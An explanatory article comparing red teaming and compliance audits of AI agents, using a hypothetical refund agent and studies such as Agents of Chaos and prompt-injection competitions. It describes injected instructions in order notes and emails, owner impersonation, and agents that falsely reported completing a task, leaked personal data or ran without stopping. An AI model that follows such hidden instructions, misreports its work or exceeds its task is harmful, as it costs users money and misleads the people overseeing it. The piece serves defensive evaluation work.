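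ZwillGen recommends sorting findings by cause as well as by severity, because different causes need different repairs. The cause may be a flaw in ordinary software, unsafe model behaviour, a fault in the software that coordinates the tools, or poor product design. The shop starts with the quickest repair, which is to add a sentence telling the agent to ignore instructions in order notes. The testers run the scenario 25 more times, and the attack never succeeds. With so few attempts, a true success rate of about 11% is still plausible, and the result covers only the version of the attack they ran.

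So the testers rewrite the note themselves, and the engineers change the payment service to accept only the original card. They can verify that rule much more directly, since the service is ordinary software that compares two card numbers and gives the same answer every time. But a customer who has since closed that card can no longer get a refund from the agent, which is one of the four losses on the shop's list. The retest must therefore include honest customers as well as thieves. The store credit was also a side effect of a repair, the one that stopped the triple refund. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that repairs can introduce new risks, so they favour several rounds of attack and repair.

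An organisation can easily stop before testing whether its repairs work. According to the summary, the Cloud Security Alliance's guide has four phases: preparation, execution, analysis and reporting. The reports include proposed repairs, but none of the phases is for testing them.

The engineers then turn each confirmed failure into an automated test. For the order notes, they save the starting state of the order, the note in several wordings, and a check that no money went to another card. They run the test whenever they change the model, the instructions or a tool. Bousetouane argues that red teaming is otherwise too episodic, because a team may find a weakness once and never test the next version for it. The saved cases don't change, though, so after a few months the engineers will have adjusted the agent until it passes them. They show whether an old fault has come back, but the shop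 still needs people to look for new ones.

### Who does the testing

The shop's own staff know its tools and can test every change on the day they make it. But they also share the assumptions behind the design, so the engineer who wrote the limit into the agent's instructions is unlikely to question whether the agent will follow it. An outside firm doesn't share those assumptions and has seen other systems fail, but it needs time to learn this system, and the shop still decides what the firm may examine.

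Some results need an expert to interpret them. Microsoft's team uses AI models to judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found them less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. The team asked experts for help in several exercises and is working with psychologists, sociologists and doctors on guidelines for testing how a chatbot responds to people in distress. For the shop, the expert may be an experienced refunds clerk who knows which stories dishonest customers tell.

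Automated attackers can easily repeat an attack many times, which lets a red team estimate how likely it is to work. Microsoft built a free tool called PyRIT because it had too many products to test by hand. The tool generates variations of an attack, carries on a conversation over many turns and scores the replies. Automated attackers can also improve with experience. *RedCodeAgent* (2025) describes one that attacks programming agents and stores its successful attacks for later use. In experiments with a small model, GPT-4o mini, as the attacker, it worked better and wasted fewer steps when it could consult more of these stored attacks.

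Automation is weaker at testing the parts that make a system an agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) reports that PyRIT does not itself run an agent's tools or track its state and permissions, and that any roles or memories in its tests are simulated. Used alone on the shop's agent, PyRIT could show that the model approved a payment to a thief, but not whether the payment service would have made it. To test that, the engineers would have to connect PyRIT to the copy of the shop and add a check of the ledger.

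It therefore makes sense for people to choose the losses, write the 12 scenarios and decide what counts as a failure, and for a program to make the 300 attempts. People then read the records of the 9 successes and a sample of the other 291, in case the program's scoring missed something.

The company that developed the model has usually tested it too, but those tests don't cover the deployer's own system. The developer can learn how readily the model obeys instructions hidden in a document, but it can't know that this shop lets warehouse staff edit order notes, or that the payment service accepts any amount. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that applications built on the same model may be open to very different attacks, and that an attack on the model alone may not work against the finished product. One of their examples is a video-processing service with an outdated component. An attacker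 could upload a malicious video file to gain access to internal parts of the system. Testing the AI model would not have revealed this flaw, which was of a kind well known in ordinary software. The repair was to update the component and isolate it from the network.

### Microsoft's hundred products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team tested over 100 products, both models and complete applications, in more than 80 operations. It only finds weaknesses, and the product teams fix them. Other groups at Microsoft run the standard safety tests, so the red team can look for harms those tests don't measure.

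Microsoft's testers most consistently found that simple attacks work. Some researchers calculate the ideal hostile input, which takes a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model. The testers often did as well or better with prompts they wrote by hand. One model that accepts both pictures and text usually refused a dangerous request when it was typed, but often complied when the same request appeared as writing on an image. In another operation, the testers extracted private user data by combining several weaknesses across an application, none of which was enough alone.

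Some operations involved no attack. To look for gender bias in an image generator, the testers wrote prompts about secretaries and bosses without specifying their sex, generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled them by hand. The team also did not always find the failure it was looking for. When it tested a family of small models in four languages, it found that safety training in English carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch.

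Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their own team's work, and they don't report how many flaws the team found, how many the product teams fixed, or how many came to light later. None of their five detailed cases involves an agent like the shop's, which acts through tools on a customer's behalf. Their lessons are good evidence of what experienced testers do and which mistakes they have learned to avoid, but not of how many failures such an exercise prevents.

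### Agents of Chaos

A more recent exercise tested only agents. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six with OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to chat channels, files and other tools. Each agent ran continuously on its own isolated machine and could send email, take part in group chats, run commands without restriction and rewrite its own instructions. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail, through both innocent interactions and deliberate attacks. *Agents of Chaos* describes eleven cases in detail and reports at least ten significant security breaches.

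In the clearest case of a false report, a researcher who wasn't the agent's owner told the agent an invented password and asked it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email. After some discussion, and with the researcher's approval, it wiped its own email setup, which destroyed its access to email, and announced that the password was gone. The owner then opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there.

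Other failures depended on how a tester approached the agent. One agent refused a direct request for the social security number in an email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including that number, a bank account number and medical details. When a researcher impersonated another agent's owner in a channel where they had already spoken, the agent noticed that the account didn't match. In a new private conversation, it had no memory of that suspicion, so it accepted the impostor and deleted the files that held its memory and settings. Both agents would have passed a test limited to one question or one session.

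Ordinary requests caused trouble as well. One agent, asked to monitor a file, started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. In another case, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they were still doing so at least nine days later. They had used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. That is a modest amount, but nothing in the setup limited how many they could use.

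The agents also withstood several attacks. One rejected more than 14 variations on a false claim of authority, and another refused to alter stored emails even though it had the technical means. In another test, a researcher emailed two agents, posing as their owner and warning that a thief had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the message, but they confirmed their decision by asking the supposedly stolen chat account whether it was genuine. This check was unreliable because the thief would have answered if the warning had been true.

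Shapira and colleagues state that they aimed to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they occur. Their design would not allow an estimate, because they didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one of them succeeded, so fewer or less patient testers might have reported that agent as secure. The agents also had far broader permissions than a careful organisation would grant, and they ran on software that still had many faults.

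A company could use the same open-ended approach to discover failures it hadn't imagined. To learn how much each failure matters, it would then have to repeat the attempt many times under fixed conditions, as the shop did with the order notes, and count both the failures and the refusals.

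## What a compliance audit checks instead

Suppose the shop starts renting out its refund agent to other online shops. The agent will be spending these clients' money, so they want proof that it is safe. They can't all send their own testers, and the red team's report covers only one version over a few weeks. They therefore ask for a report from an independent auditor, as buyers of business software usually do.

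### How an audit proceeds

In the United States, a compliance audit often results in a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm produces under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The auditor compares the company's controls with published criteria. Controls are the things a company does to keep risks down, such as requiring a manager's approval for large refunds. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity. Processing integrity means that a system does its work completely, accurately and with authorisation.

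The company largely sets the scope of the audit with two documents, a description of its system and a statement by its managers that the controls meet the chosen criteria. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year, by interviewing staff, watching procedures, reading documents and sampling records. The report lists the tests and any exceptions, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls met the criteria in all material respects.

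A clean opinion gives reasonable assurance, a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, that the controls in the description worked during that period. It doesn't establish that every refund was correct, that the controls would stop a determined thief, or that they still worked a week later. It also leaves out much of what is new about agents. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that risks such as prompt injection fall outside SOC 2's scope.

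Whether the auditor notices the triple refund could depend on which criteria the shop chooses. If the shop chooses security alone, the auditor may never look at the refund, because nobody broke in. If the shop adds processing integrity, paying one customer three times is plainly a failure.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An auditor from a certification body first reads the organisation's documents, then checks whether staff follow them, and returns every year. As Zeltser says, the certificate covers the management system, not the agent's behaviour. The shop could probably get a certificate by showing that it had assessed the risk of wrongful refunds, chosen a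 way to handle it and reviewed that choice, even if the chosen measure was only a sentence in the agent's instructions.

Much of an auditor's work is confirming that such decisions exist on paper. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers*, an auditor confirms that policies exist and have version numbers, looks for a senior manager's sign-off, and examines training logs. A requirement from HITRUST, which runs a security certification scheme, goes further. The organisation must evaluate at least twice a year whether it needs more protection against attacks on its models and training data, document the evaluation, and carry out any measures it considers necessary. An organisation would seem to meet this requirement without adding any protection if each documented evaluation concluded that none was needed.

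### The refund agent in the auditor's file

By now the shop has moved the $200 limit from the agent's instructions into the payment service. A SOC 2 auditor would inspect that setting and otherwise collect much the same evidence as the shop's first auditor. The auditor would correctly report "no exceptions noted" for the limit.

The auditor also must check whether the log is complete enough to sample from. Suppose it contains 10,000 completed refunds for the year, while the bank ledger contains 10,002 payments. The auditor traces the two payments missing from the log and finds that they were for the coffee machine.

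Even then, the auditor might issue a clean opinion. If the average refund is $60, the $360 overpayment is 0.06% of the year's $600,000 in refunds. The auditor could list it as an exception, record that the engineers have since fixed the cause, and conclude that the controls worked in all material respects. A client who reads only the opinion wouldn't learn about the overpayment.

The warehouse worker's attack would appear in the file only because the red team found it. The shop now has a rule that refunds go to the original card, which the auditor can inspect and test. If nobody had thought of the order notes, there would be no control to test and no entry in the file, and a client reading the report wouldn't notice that anything was missing.

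| | Compliance audit | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Does the organisation meet these requirements? | Can someone make the agent cause this loss? |
| Choice of cases | A sample of ordinary records | Cases designed to fail, revised after each attempt |
| Evidence | Policies, interviews, settings and logs | The agent's actions and the accounts they affect |
| Who sets the scope | The authors of the criteria and the client's managers | The client and the testers, using a threat model |
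| What a pass means | The auditor found no significant departure from the requirements | These testers, with this access and time, did not succeed |
| What follows a finding | An exception in the report, a response from managers, and a check at the next audit | A repair, a new attack on the repair, and a saved test |

Compliance audits and red teaming overlap in practice, because an auditor can run tests and a red teamer can read policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, makes a similar distinction between two kinds of outside assessment. A confirmatory assessment examines whether a developer ran its own tests properly and drew sound conclusions from them, while a robustness assessment applies independent methods.

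### What audits do better

An auditor can find out in a few interviews whether former employees still have passwords, whether anyone reads the alerts at night, and who has the authority to switch the agent off. The red team's 12 scenarios can't show any of this. Some of these faults matter only after something else has gone wrong, so a tester who never reaches that point won't find them.

Audits are also easier to compare. A buyer choosing between two refund agents can read two reports that use the same criteria. Red-team reports may come from testers with different skill, time and access, so the agent with fewer findings may simply have been tested less thoroughly. An accounting firm can also lose its licence for signing a false opinion, whereas most red teamers answer only to their client.

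An auditor can also verify that failures were repaired, which a red-teaming exercise can easily leave out. Suppose the shop requires engineers to repair every confirmed failure within 30 days and testers to attack the repair. The auditor asks for the two findings, the software changes and the retest results, and can see within an hour whether the shop followed its rule. This check prevents one common problem, in which red teaming becomes a formality because nobody repairs the failures it finds.

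### The case for deeper audits

Audits can cover more than paperwork. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving outside auditors deep access to the companies that develop the most capable models. The auditors would check a company's claims against non-public evidence, including staff interviews, records of decisions and the models themselves. The proposal doesn't cover companies that only deploy someone else's model, as the shop does, but much of the reasoning applies to them too.

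Brundage and colleagues are mainly concerned about what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor correctly assesses one part but is wrong about the whole. An auditor might examine a company's best-behaved system and miss a riskier one. The company might change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as with the shop's slow payment service and persistent agent. The company might also guard its public product well but leave its internal systems exposed.

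To make clear how far readers can rely on an audit, the paper defines four assurance levels:

- At level 1, auditors test one system for a few weeks or months and take most of the company's statements at face value. They can find glaring problems, but not gaps between documents and practice, or deliberate concealment. The authors' rough estimate of the cost is $300,000 to $600,000.
- At level 2, auditors spend months collecting direct evidence. They repeat some of the company's own tests, attack the system more extensively, and check that the model they examined is the one in use. They can detect sloppiness and selective reporting, but could still miss problems in whatever they didn't sample. This might cost $1 million or more.
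- At level 3, auditors stay for years, with full access and the authority to examine anything. They should detect most concealment, but not sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself.
- At level 4, the checks are meant to hold even against a company that is trying hard to cheat, and could support an international treaty.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. In a conversation for Lawfare, Brundage discussed the risk of deception as the "Volkswagen problem" (Rozenshtein and Brundage 2026). Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The safeguards that Brundage and colleagues propose against such deception include test environments in which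 the company can't watch or influence the auditors' work.

The proposal would make red teaming part of the audit. The paper draws on penetration testing, in which hired hackers try to break into a computer system, to argue that people often assess security better by creatively looking for unexpected failures than by following a static checklist. It also acknowledges that overly rigid standards could turn audits into "procedural box-ticking", while loose ones would let companies shop for a friendly auditor. It therefore recommends an independent body to inspect the auditors and withdraw their credentials if necessary, like the one the United States created for auditors of company accounts after the Enron scandal.

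The paper bases its argument on other industries rather than on a trial. It cites a few cases in which outside testing of AI systems led developers to fix problems before release, but it has no data on how many more failures a level 2 audit would find than a level 1 audit. Its lead author, Brundage, also has a stake in the idea, having founded an institute that campaigns for such audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). These prices also rule out an audit for a shop with a $200 refund limit.

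### Rules that require someone to attack the system

Several certificates and laws already combine audits with adversarial testing, but they differ greatly in how hard anyone has to try.

NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI, AI 600-1, suggests red teaming among many other actions and discusses who might do it, from members of the public to specialists. The guidance is voluntary, so an organisation can claim to follow it after an afternoon of casual testing. Under *Statement 28* of the Digital Transformation Agency's standard for the Australian government, agencies "must" test safety measures by fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose, but only "should" do red teaming. An Australian agency running the shop's agent would therefore have to do the kind of test that reveals the triple refund, but could skip the red-team test involving the fraudster.

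The main American state laws on frontier models focus on developers' documentation. Brundage and colleagues say that existing rules contain few substantive safety standards and generally require companies only to have some kind of safety and security policy. In their comparison, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover misuse and unintended behaviour only partially. An auditor who checks a developer against its own policy can catch violations, but the developer can easily comply if the policy commits it to little.

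Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce large-scale risks. They must use state-of-the-art protocols and tools, so a regulator could reject a token exercise. But the article doesn't specify a number of attempts, a minimum duration or an outside tester. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's related provisions.

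Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply. Its safety chapter calls for qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories also commit to keeping documentation on each model for at least ten years. Neither the article nor the code would require anyone to test the shop's agent, because both apply to the developer of the underlying model.

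AIUC-1 does cover agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched this certification in 2025 with more than 50 controls. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the company's staff help the client fill any gaps, then attack the agent in several ways, including prompt injections and attempts to extract data or trigger unsafe tool calls. BSI, a standards and certification body, then carries out a separate audit, which its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes as an assessment of the client's governance, policies, processes and operational controls. According to Zeltser, the company repeats its technical tests every quarter.

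That is much closer to the shop's own exercise than a SOC 2 audit is, but a client could still make it superficial by narrowing the scope. Zeltser observes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the client decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. The shop could submit a version that reads emails and looks up orders but can't see the order notes. Documents alone can satisfy some controls in the more judgement-based areas of safety and society. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

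The incentives are mixed too. The client chooses the auditor, while the Underwriting Company writes the framework, runs the attacks, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies, whose ratings became inflated before the 2008 financial crisis partly because the companies they rated paid them. The founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified unsafe agents. This is the economic theory's argument for insurers, and it has some force, but only for losses that the policy covers. The people who help a client close gaps also work for the company that then tests the result. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between auditing and consulting to prevent this kind of conflict.

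The EU's rules for banks are the hardest to satisfy with a superficial test. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms that the authorities select to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Specialists first study who is likely to attack the firm and how. A red team then spends at least 12 weeks imitating those attackers on the live systems behind the firm's critical functions, without most of the defenders knowing. Afterwards, the red team and the defenders review the attacks together.

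The firm also has less control over the result than the shop had over its own red team. The authority must approve the scope. A firm that uses its own staff must bring in outside testers for every third test, and the largest banks must use them every time. After the test, the firm submits its findings and a repair plan, and the authority confirms in writing that the test met the requirements.

Testing live systems also avoids a weakness of the shop's approach, which tests a copy that may differ from the real system in some way that matters. But it is riskier, because a mistake could stop real payments, and the firm has to manage that risk throughout. Even this demanding test might miss a faulty agent, because the rules were written for banks' computer systems generally. A team that gets in through a stolen password may never need to send the agent an email.

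### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits but does not require good results. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year to test the tool for racial and gender bias. They must publish a summary and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. But an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 and keeps using the tool has still complied with Local Law 144, which sets no minimum.

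For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posing as job seekers searched for the audit reports and notices of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect, and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because an employer is covered only if the tool carries enough weight in its decisions, for instance more than any other factor, and employers judge that for themselves. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. A missing report might mean that the employer has no such tool, considers itself exempt, or has ignored the law. The study's term for this is "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is true.

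Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals* explains that the researchers thought employers were more likely to publish favourable audits and withhold the rest. An unfavourable audit could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day ($547,500 a year). The published audits could therefore be misleading as a group even if each one was accurate.

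Gutierrez and Metaxa (2025) gathered the 116 public audits they could find up to early November 2024 and reported extensive difficulties locating the documents and extracting information from them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

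The state's auditors also ran a test that was closer to red teaming. They called the city's 311 helpline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. The city relied on complaints to find violations, so the misrouting could have hidden many of them. Reading the complaints file would not have revealed this problem, because the file held only complaints that had reached the department.

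According to a newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or publish an audit. DLA Piper reports that the city has accepted most of the recommendations and plans to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The state's review shows that auditors can find real failures when they look beyond the documents they receive. Neither the state nor the city tested how many of the tools discriminate.

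### The allegations against Delve

The employers in New York may have complied with a weak law, but the accusations against Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, concern whether some audits took place at all. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused the company in *Delve* of "fake compliance as a service" and of hosting web pages that listed security measures its clients had never put in place. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the central claims are that evidence was fabricated for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an information-security standard, and that audit firms approved reports without proper testing.

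These are allegations, which IANS treats as unproven. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, considers them specific enough to take seriously but says he has not verified them. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a post on a compliance-industry blog, says that the evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports, and that an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports found conclusions written in advance. A draft with a conclusion already in it could be evidence of fraud or a template that an auditor was meant to correct, and the spreadsheet alone isn't enough to tell which.

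If the allegations are true, stricter criteria would not have helped, because nobody was applying the existing ones. IANS warns that liability could then fall on the companies that relied on the certificates. A red team could just as easily invent a report that it attacked an agent for two weeks and found nothing. In both cases a buyer can ask for some of the underlying records. An auditor who really sampled 25 refunds can say which ones they were, and the buyer can trace a few of them to the bank.

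## Experiments that attack AI agents

A client that rents the shop's refund agent can ask which AI model it runs on and look up how that model fared under attack. Developers and security companies publish these results, usually as an attack success rate from a controlled experiment. The researchers build the setting themselves, so they know what the agent did, and they can repeat an attack thousands of times on a dozen models. But the same model can fail 0.5% of the time by one measure and 63% by another, so the client needs to know where the attacks came from and how the researchers counted successful ones.

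### A simulated workplace with a hidden instruction

Several of these experiments build on AgentDojo, a free testing framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office, a travel service, a Slack workspace and a bank. In each test, a user gives the agent a legitimate task that requires reading emails, files or other material. The researchers have placed an instruction in that material, such as to send a login code to a stranger. A program checks whether the agent followed the instruction.

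The program should also check whether the agent finished the user's task, because an agent that does very little is hard to hijack. Reflection, an AI company, measured both hijacking and task completion for its own model, Beam, and ten others in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra followed the hidden instruction in only 1.2% of one set of tests. But without an attack, it completed only 61% of the tasks in that set and 22% in a second set, while most of the other models completed over 75% in both. Reflection notes that Nemotron's low hijacking rate is partly due to the model not acting at all.

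### Old attacks and new ones

The cleanest comparison between a fixed test set and newly written attacks comes from the US government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In January 2025 it attacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted hijacking in AgentDojo. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, so an attack couldn't succeed merely by fitting the tasks its writers had seen. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, including a bank and a travel service,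 though they weren't written for those settings.

Both measurements used the same model. It resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor, so the 11% reflected real progress, but a buyer could learn almost nothing from that figure about what a few determined people could do.

A fixed set of tests can also leave out whole kinds of harm. CAISI added tests for three attacks that AgentDojo had not covered. The hidden instruction told the agent to run a program from an untrusted address, send out all the user's files, or email a personalised phishing message to everyone the user was meeting. The agent frequently complied with all three.

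Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model now, but Reflection's figures from November 2026 suggest that the gap persists. Its researchers ran Beam through 949 tests using one fixed message in which the attacker poses as the user. Beam obeyed 3.1% of the time. When they added a short policy telling the agent to treat tool outputs as data and never as instructions, the rate fell to 0.3%. Reflection also hired the security company Gray Swan, whose automated attacker, Shade, could make up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Single attempts rarely worked, but in most scenarios Shade eventually found one that did.

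This comparison is less controlled than CAISI's. Gray Swan used different scenarios and software, apparently without Reflection's policy, so these results don't show whether the policy would withstand a long search for attacks.

Another pair of Reflection's tests involves a malicious user instead of a hidden message. In the fixed version, a model continues a prepared record that stops just before a harmful action. Eight of the 13 models never took that action. In the adaptive version, a second AI model plays the user. It starts with a harmless request and works towards the harmful one over up to 15 turns, changing its approach after each refusal. The same eight models failed this test between 4% and 37% of the time. The scoring accounts for some of the increase, because an agent could fail by taking one step towards the goal even if it refused later. Still, a buyer using the fixed test would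 have ranked all eight equal, even though one of them failed the adaptive test more than eight times as often as another.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about published defences, which stronger adaptive attacks were able to bypass.

### Paying the public to attack

Competitions let researchers collect new attacks from large numbers of people. Gray Swan held one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with AISI among its sponsors. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, competing for $171,800 in prizes. The 44 scenarios included a medical assistant that must not reveal another patient's records. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, but they saw its responses immediately and could revise their attacks. Automated judges scored the attacks, and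 experts from the US and British institutes ruled on appeals.

Participants succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model failed repeatedly on all the forbidden behaviours. Attacks typed into the chat worked 5.7% of the time on average, while instructions hidden in outside material worked 27.1% of the time. (The paper calculates these rates per user session, so they are higher than 62,000 divided by 1.8 million.) For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised payment, the rates were 4.2% for chat attacks and 36.8% for hidden instructions. A team that tests an agent only by chatting with it, as contestants did with the models at DEF CON, would miss most of these failures.

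The next contest tested only hidden instructions. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. In one of these, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The summary looks ordinary, so the user misses the deadline.

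All 13 models failed at least some of the time, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attempt counted as a failure only if the model took the harmful action and its reply didn't reveal the attack. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply revealed the attack in nearly half of those. The 16% figure would be more useful to the shop, because a refund to a thief costs $180 whether or not the agent mentions it.

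Successful attacks accumulated at a fairly steady rate for every model until the contest ended. Participants may still have been finding new weaknesses or reusing attacks that had already worked. Both happened to some extent, since four people supplied nearly all the attacks that worked across many scenarios with only small changes.

Attacks also carried over between models, mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, a partner in the contest, suggests that the most widely effective attacks exploit weaknesses that many models share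 in how they follow instructions.

So if the shop's engineers save attacks that beat a weak model and rerun them on a strong one, they will get a reassuring result that is little evidence that the strong model is secure. If they follow the theorists' advice and have a different model check the agent's work, a hostile email that deceives the agent may also deceive the checker if the checker reads it.

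### One model, six success rates

The published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 depend heavily on the counting method. The first three rows come from Dziemian and colleagues, and the others from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports an earlier Gray Swan benchmark that used very strong attacks.

| What the researchers counted | Success rate |
|---|---|
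| All attempts on the model in the competition | 0.5% |
| Attacks that had already beaten at least one model, rerun on this one | 2.5% |
| Competition scenarios in which anyone succeeded at least once | 35% (13 of 37) |
| Very strong attacks, 1 attempt | 4.7% |
| Very strong attacks, within 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Very strong attacks, within 100 attempts | 63% |

None of these is the true rate. The 0.5% includes beginners' first attempts, and participants chose which scenarios to attack and how often. They could also see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, so the competition's 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

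An attacker who can try again cares most about the share of scenarios in which an attack eventually succeeds. Reflection reports this share for Beam alongside the success rate per attempt, because Gray Swan's automated attacker deliberately explores many approaches that fail, which makes the rate per attempt look low.

The last three rows also show that the simple formula for repeated attempts overestimates the attacker's success, especially over many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, an attacker would succeed 38% of the time within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 34% and 63%. CAISI also repeated attacks for five harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, although equal and independent chances would have made success practically certain. Both gaps probably arise because attacks succeed almost at once in some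 scenarios and keep failing in others however often the attacker tries.

Like the shop's 3%, an average over scenarios doesn't show which losses are likely. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to copying the user's five largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. Agents often ran a malicious program, which can give an attacker control of the user's computer, but they sent out large amounts of data much less often.

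### Scores in system cards

Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 has some of the lowest so far. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, quotes success rates of 0.2% on the first attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Among other developers' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate within 15 attempts, at 16.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 20.0%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked in 129 scenarios with a browser agent.

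These are large differences, and a buyer with no other information should prefer the model at 2% to the one at 20%. But the test seems to use a fixed set of attacks. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, describes it as 1,130 widely applicable attacks in 28 scenarios, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan, AISI and CAISI. If people wrote those attacks while working on earlier models, the 2.0% measures how well Opus 5 resists attacks meant for its predecessors and rivals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 11% was the same kind of measurement, taken before anyone wrote attacks for that model. Opus 5 may well resist attacks written for it much better than Sonnet did, but people would have to attack Opus 5 itself to find out.

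Fixed sets also become less useful over time. According to TechFeed, this one replaced an older benchmark that Claude models had almost saturated, meaning they failed too rarely for their scores to distinguish them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) likewise describes commonly used robustness tests as saturated by the company's latest models. Near-perfect scores alone don't show whether models have improved or were trained on attacks that resemble the test.

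Competition organisers try to keep up by holding new contests. After the one that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, Gray Swan ran five more between January and August 2026. It also uses what participants discover to write tests for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results launched in December 2026. The tracker covers 78 model releases, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

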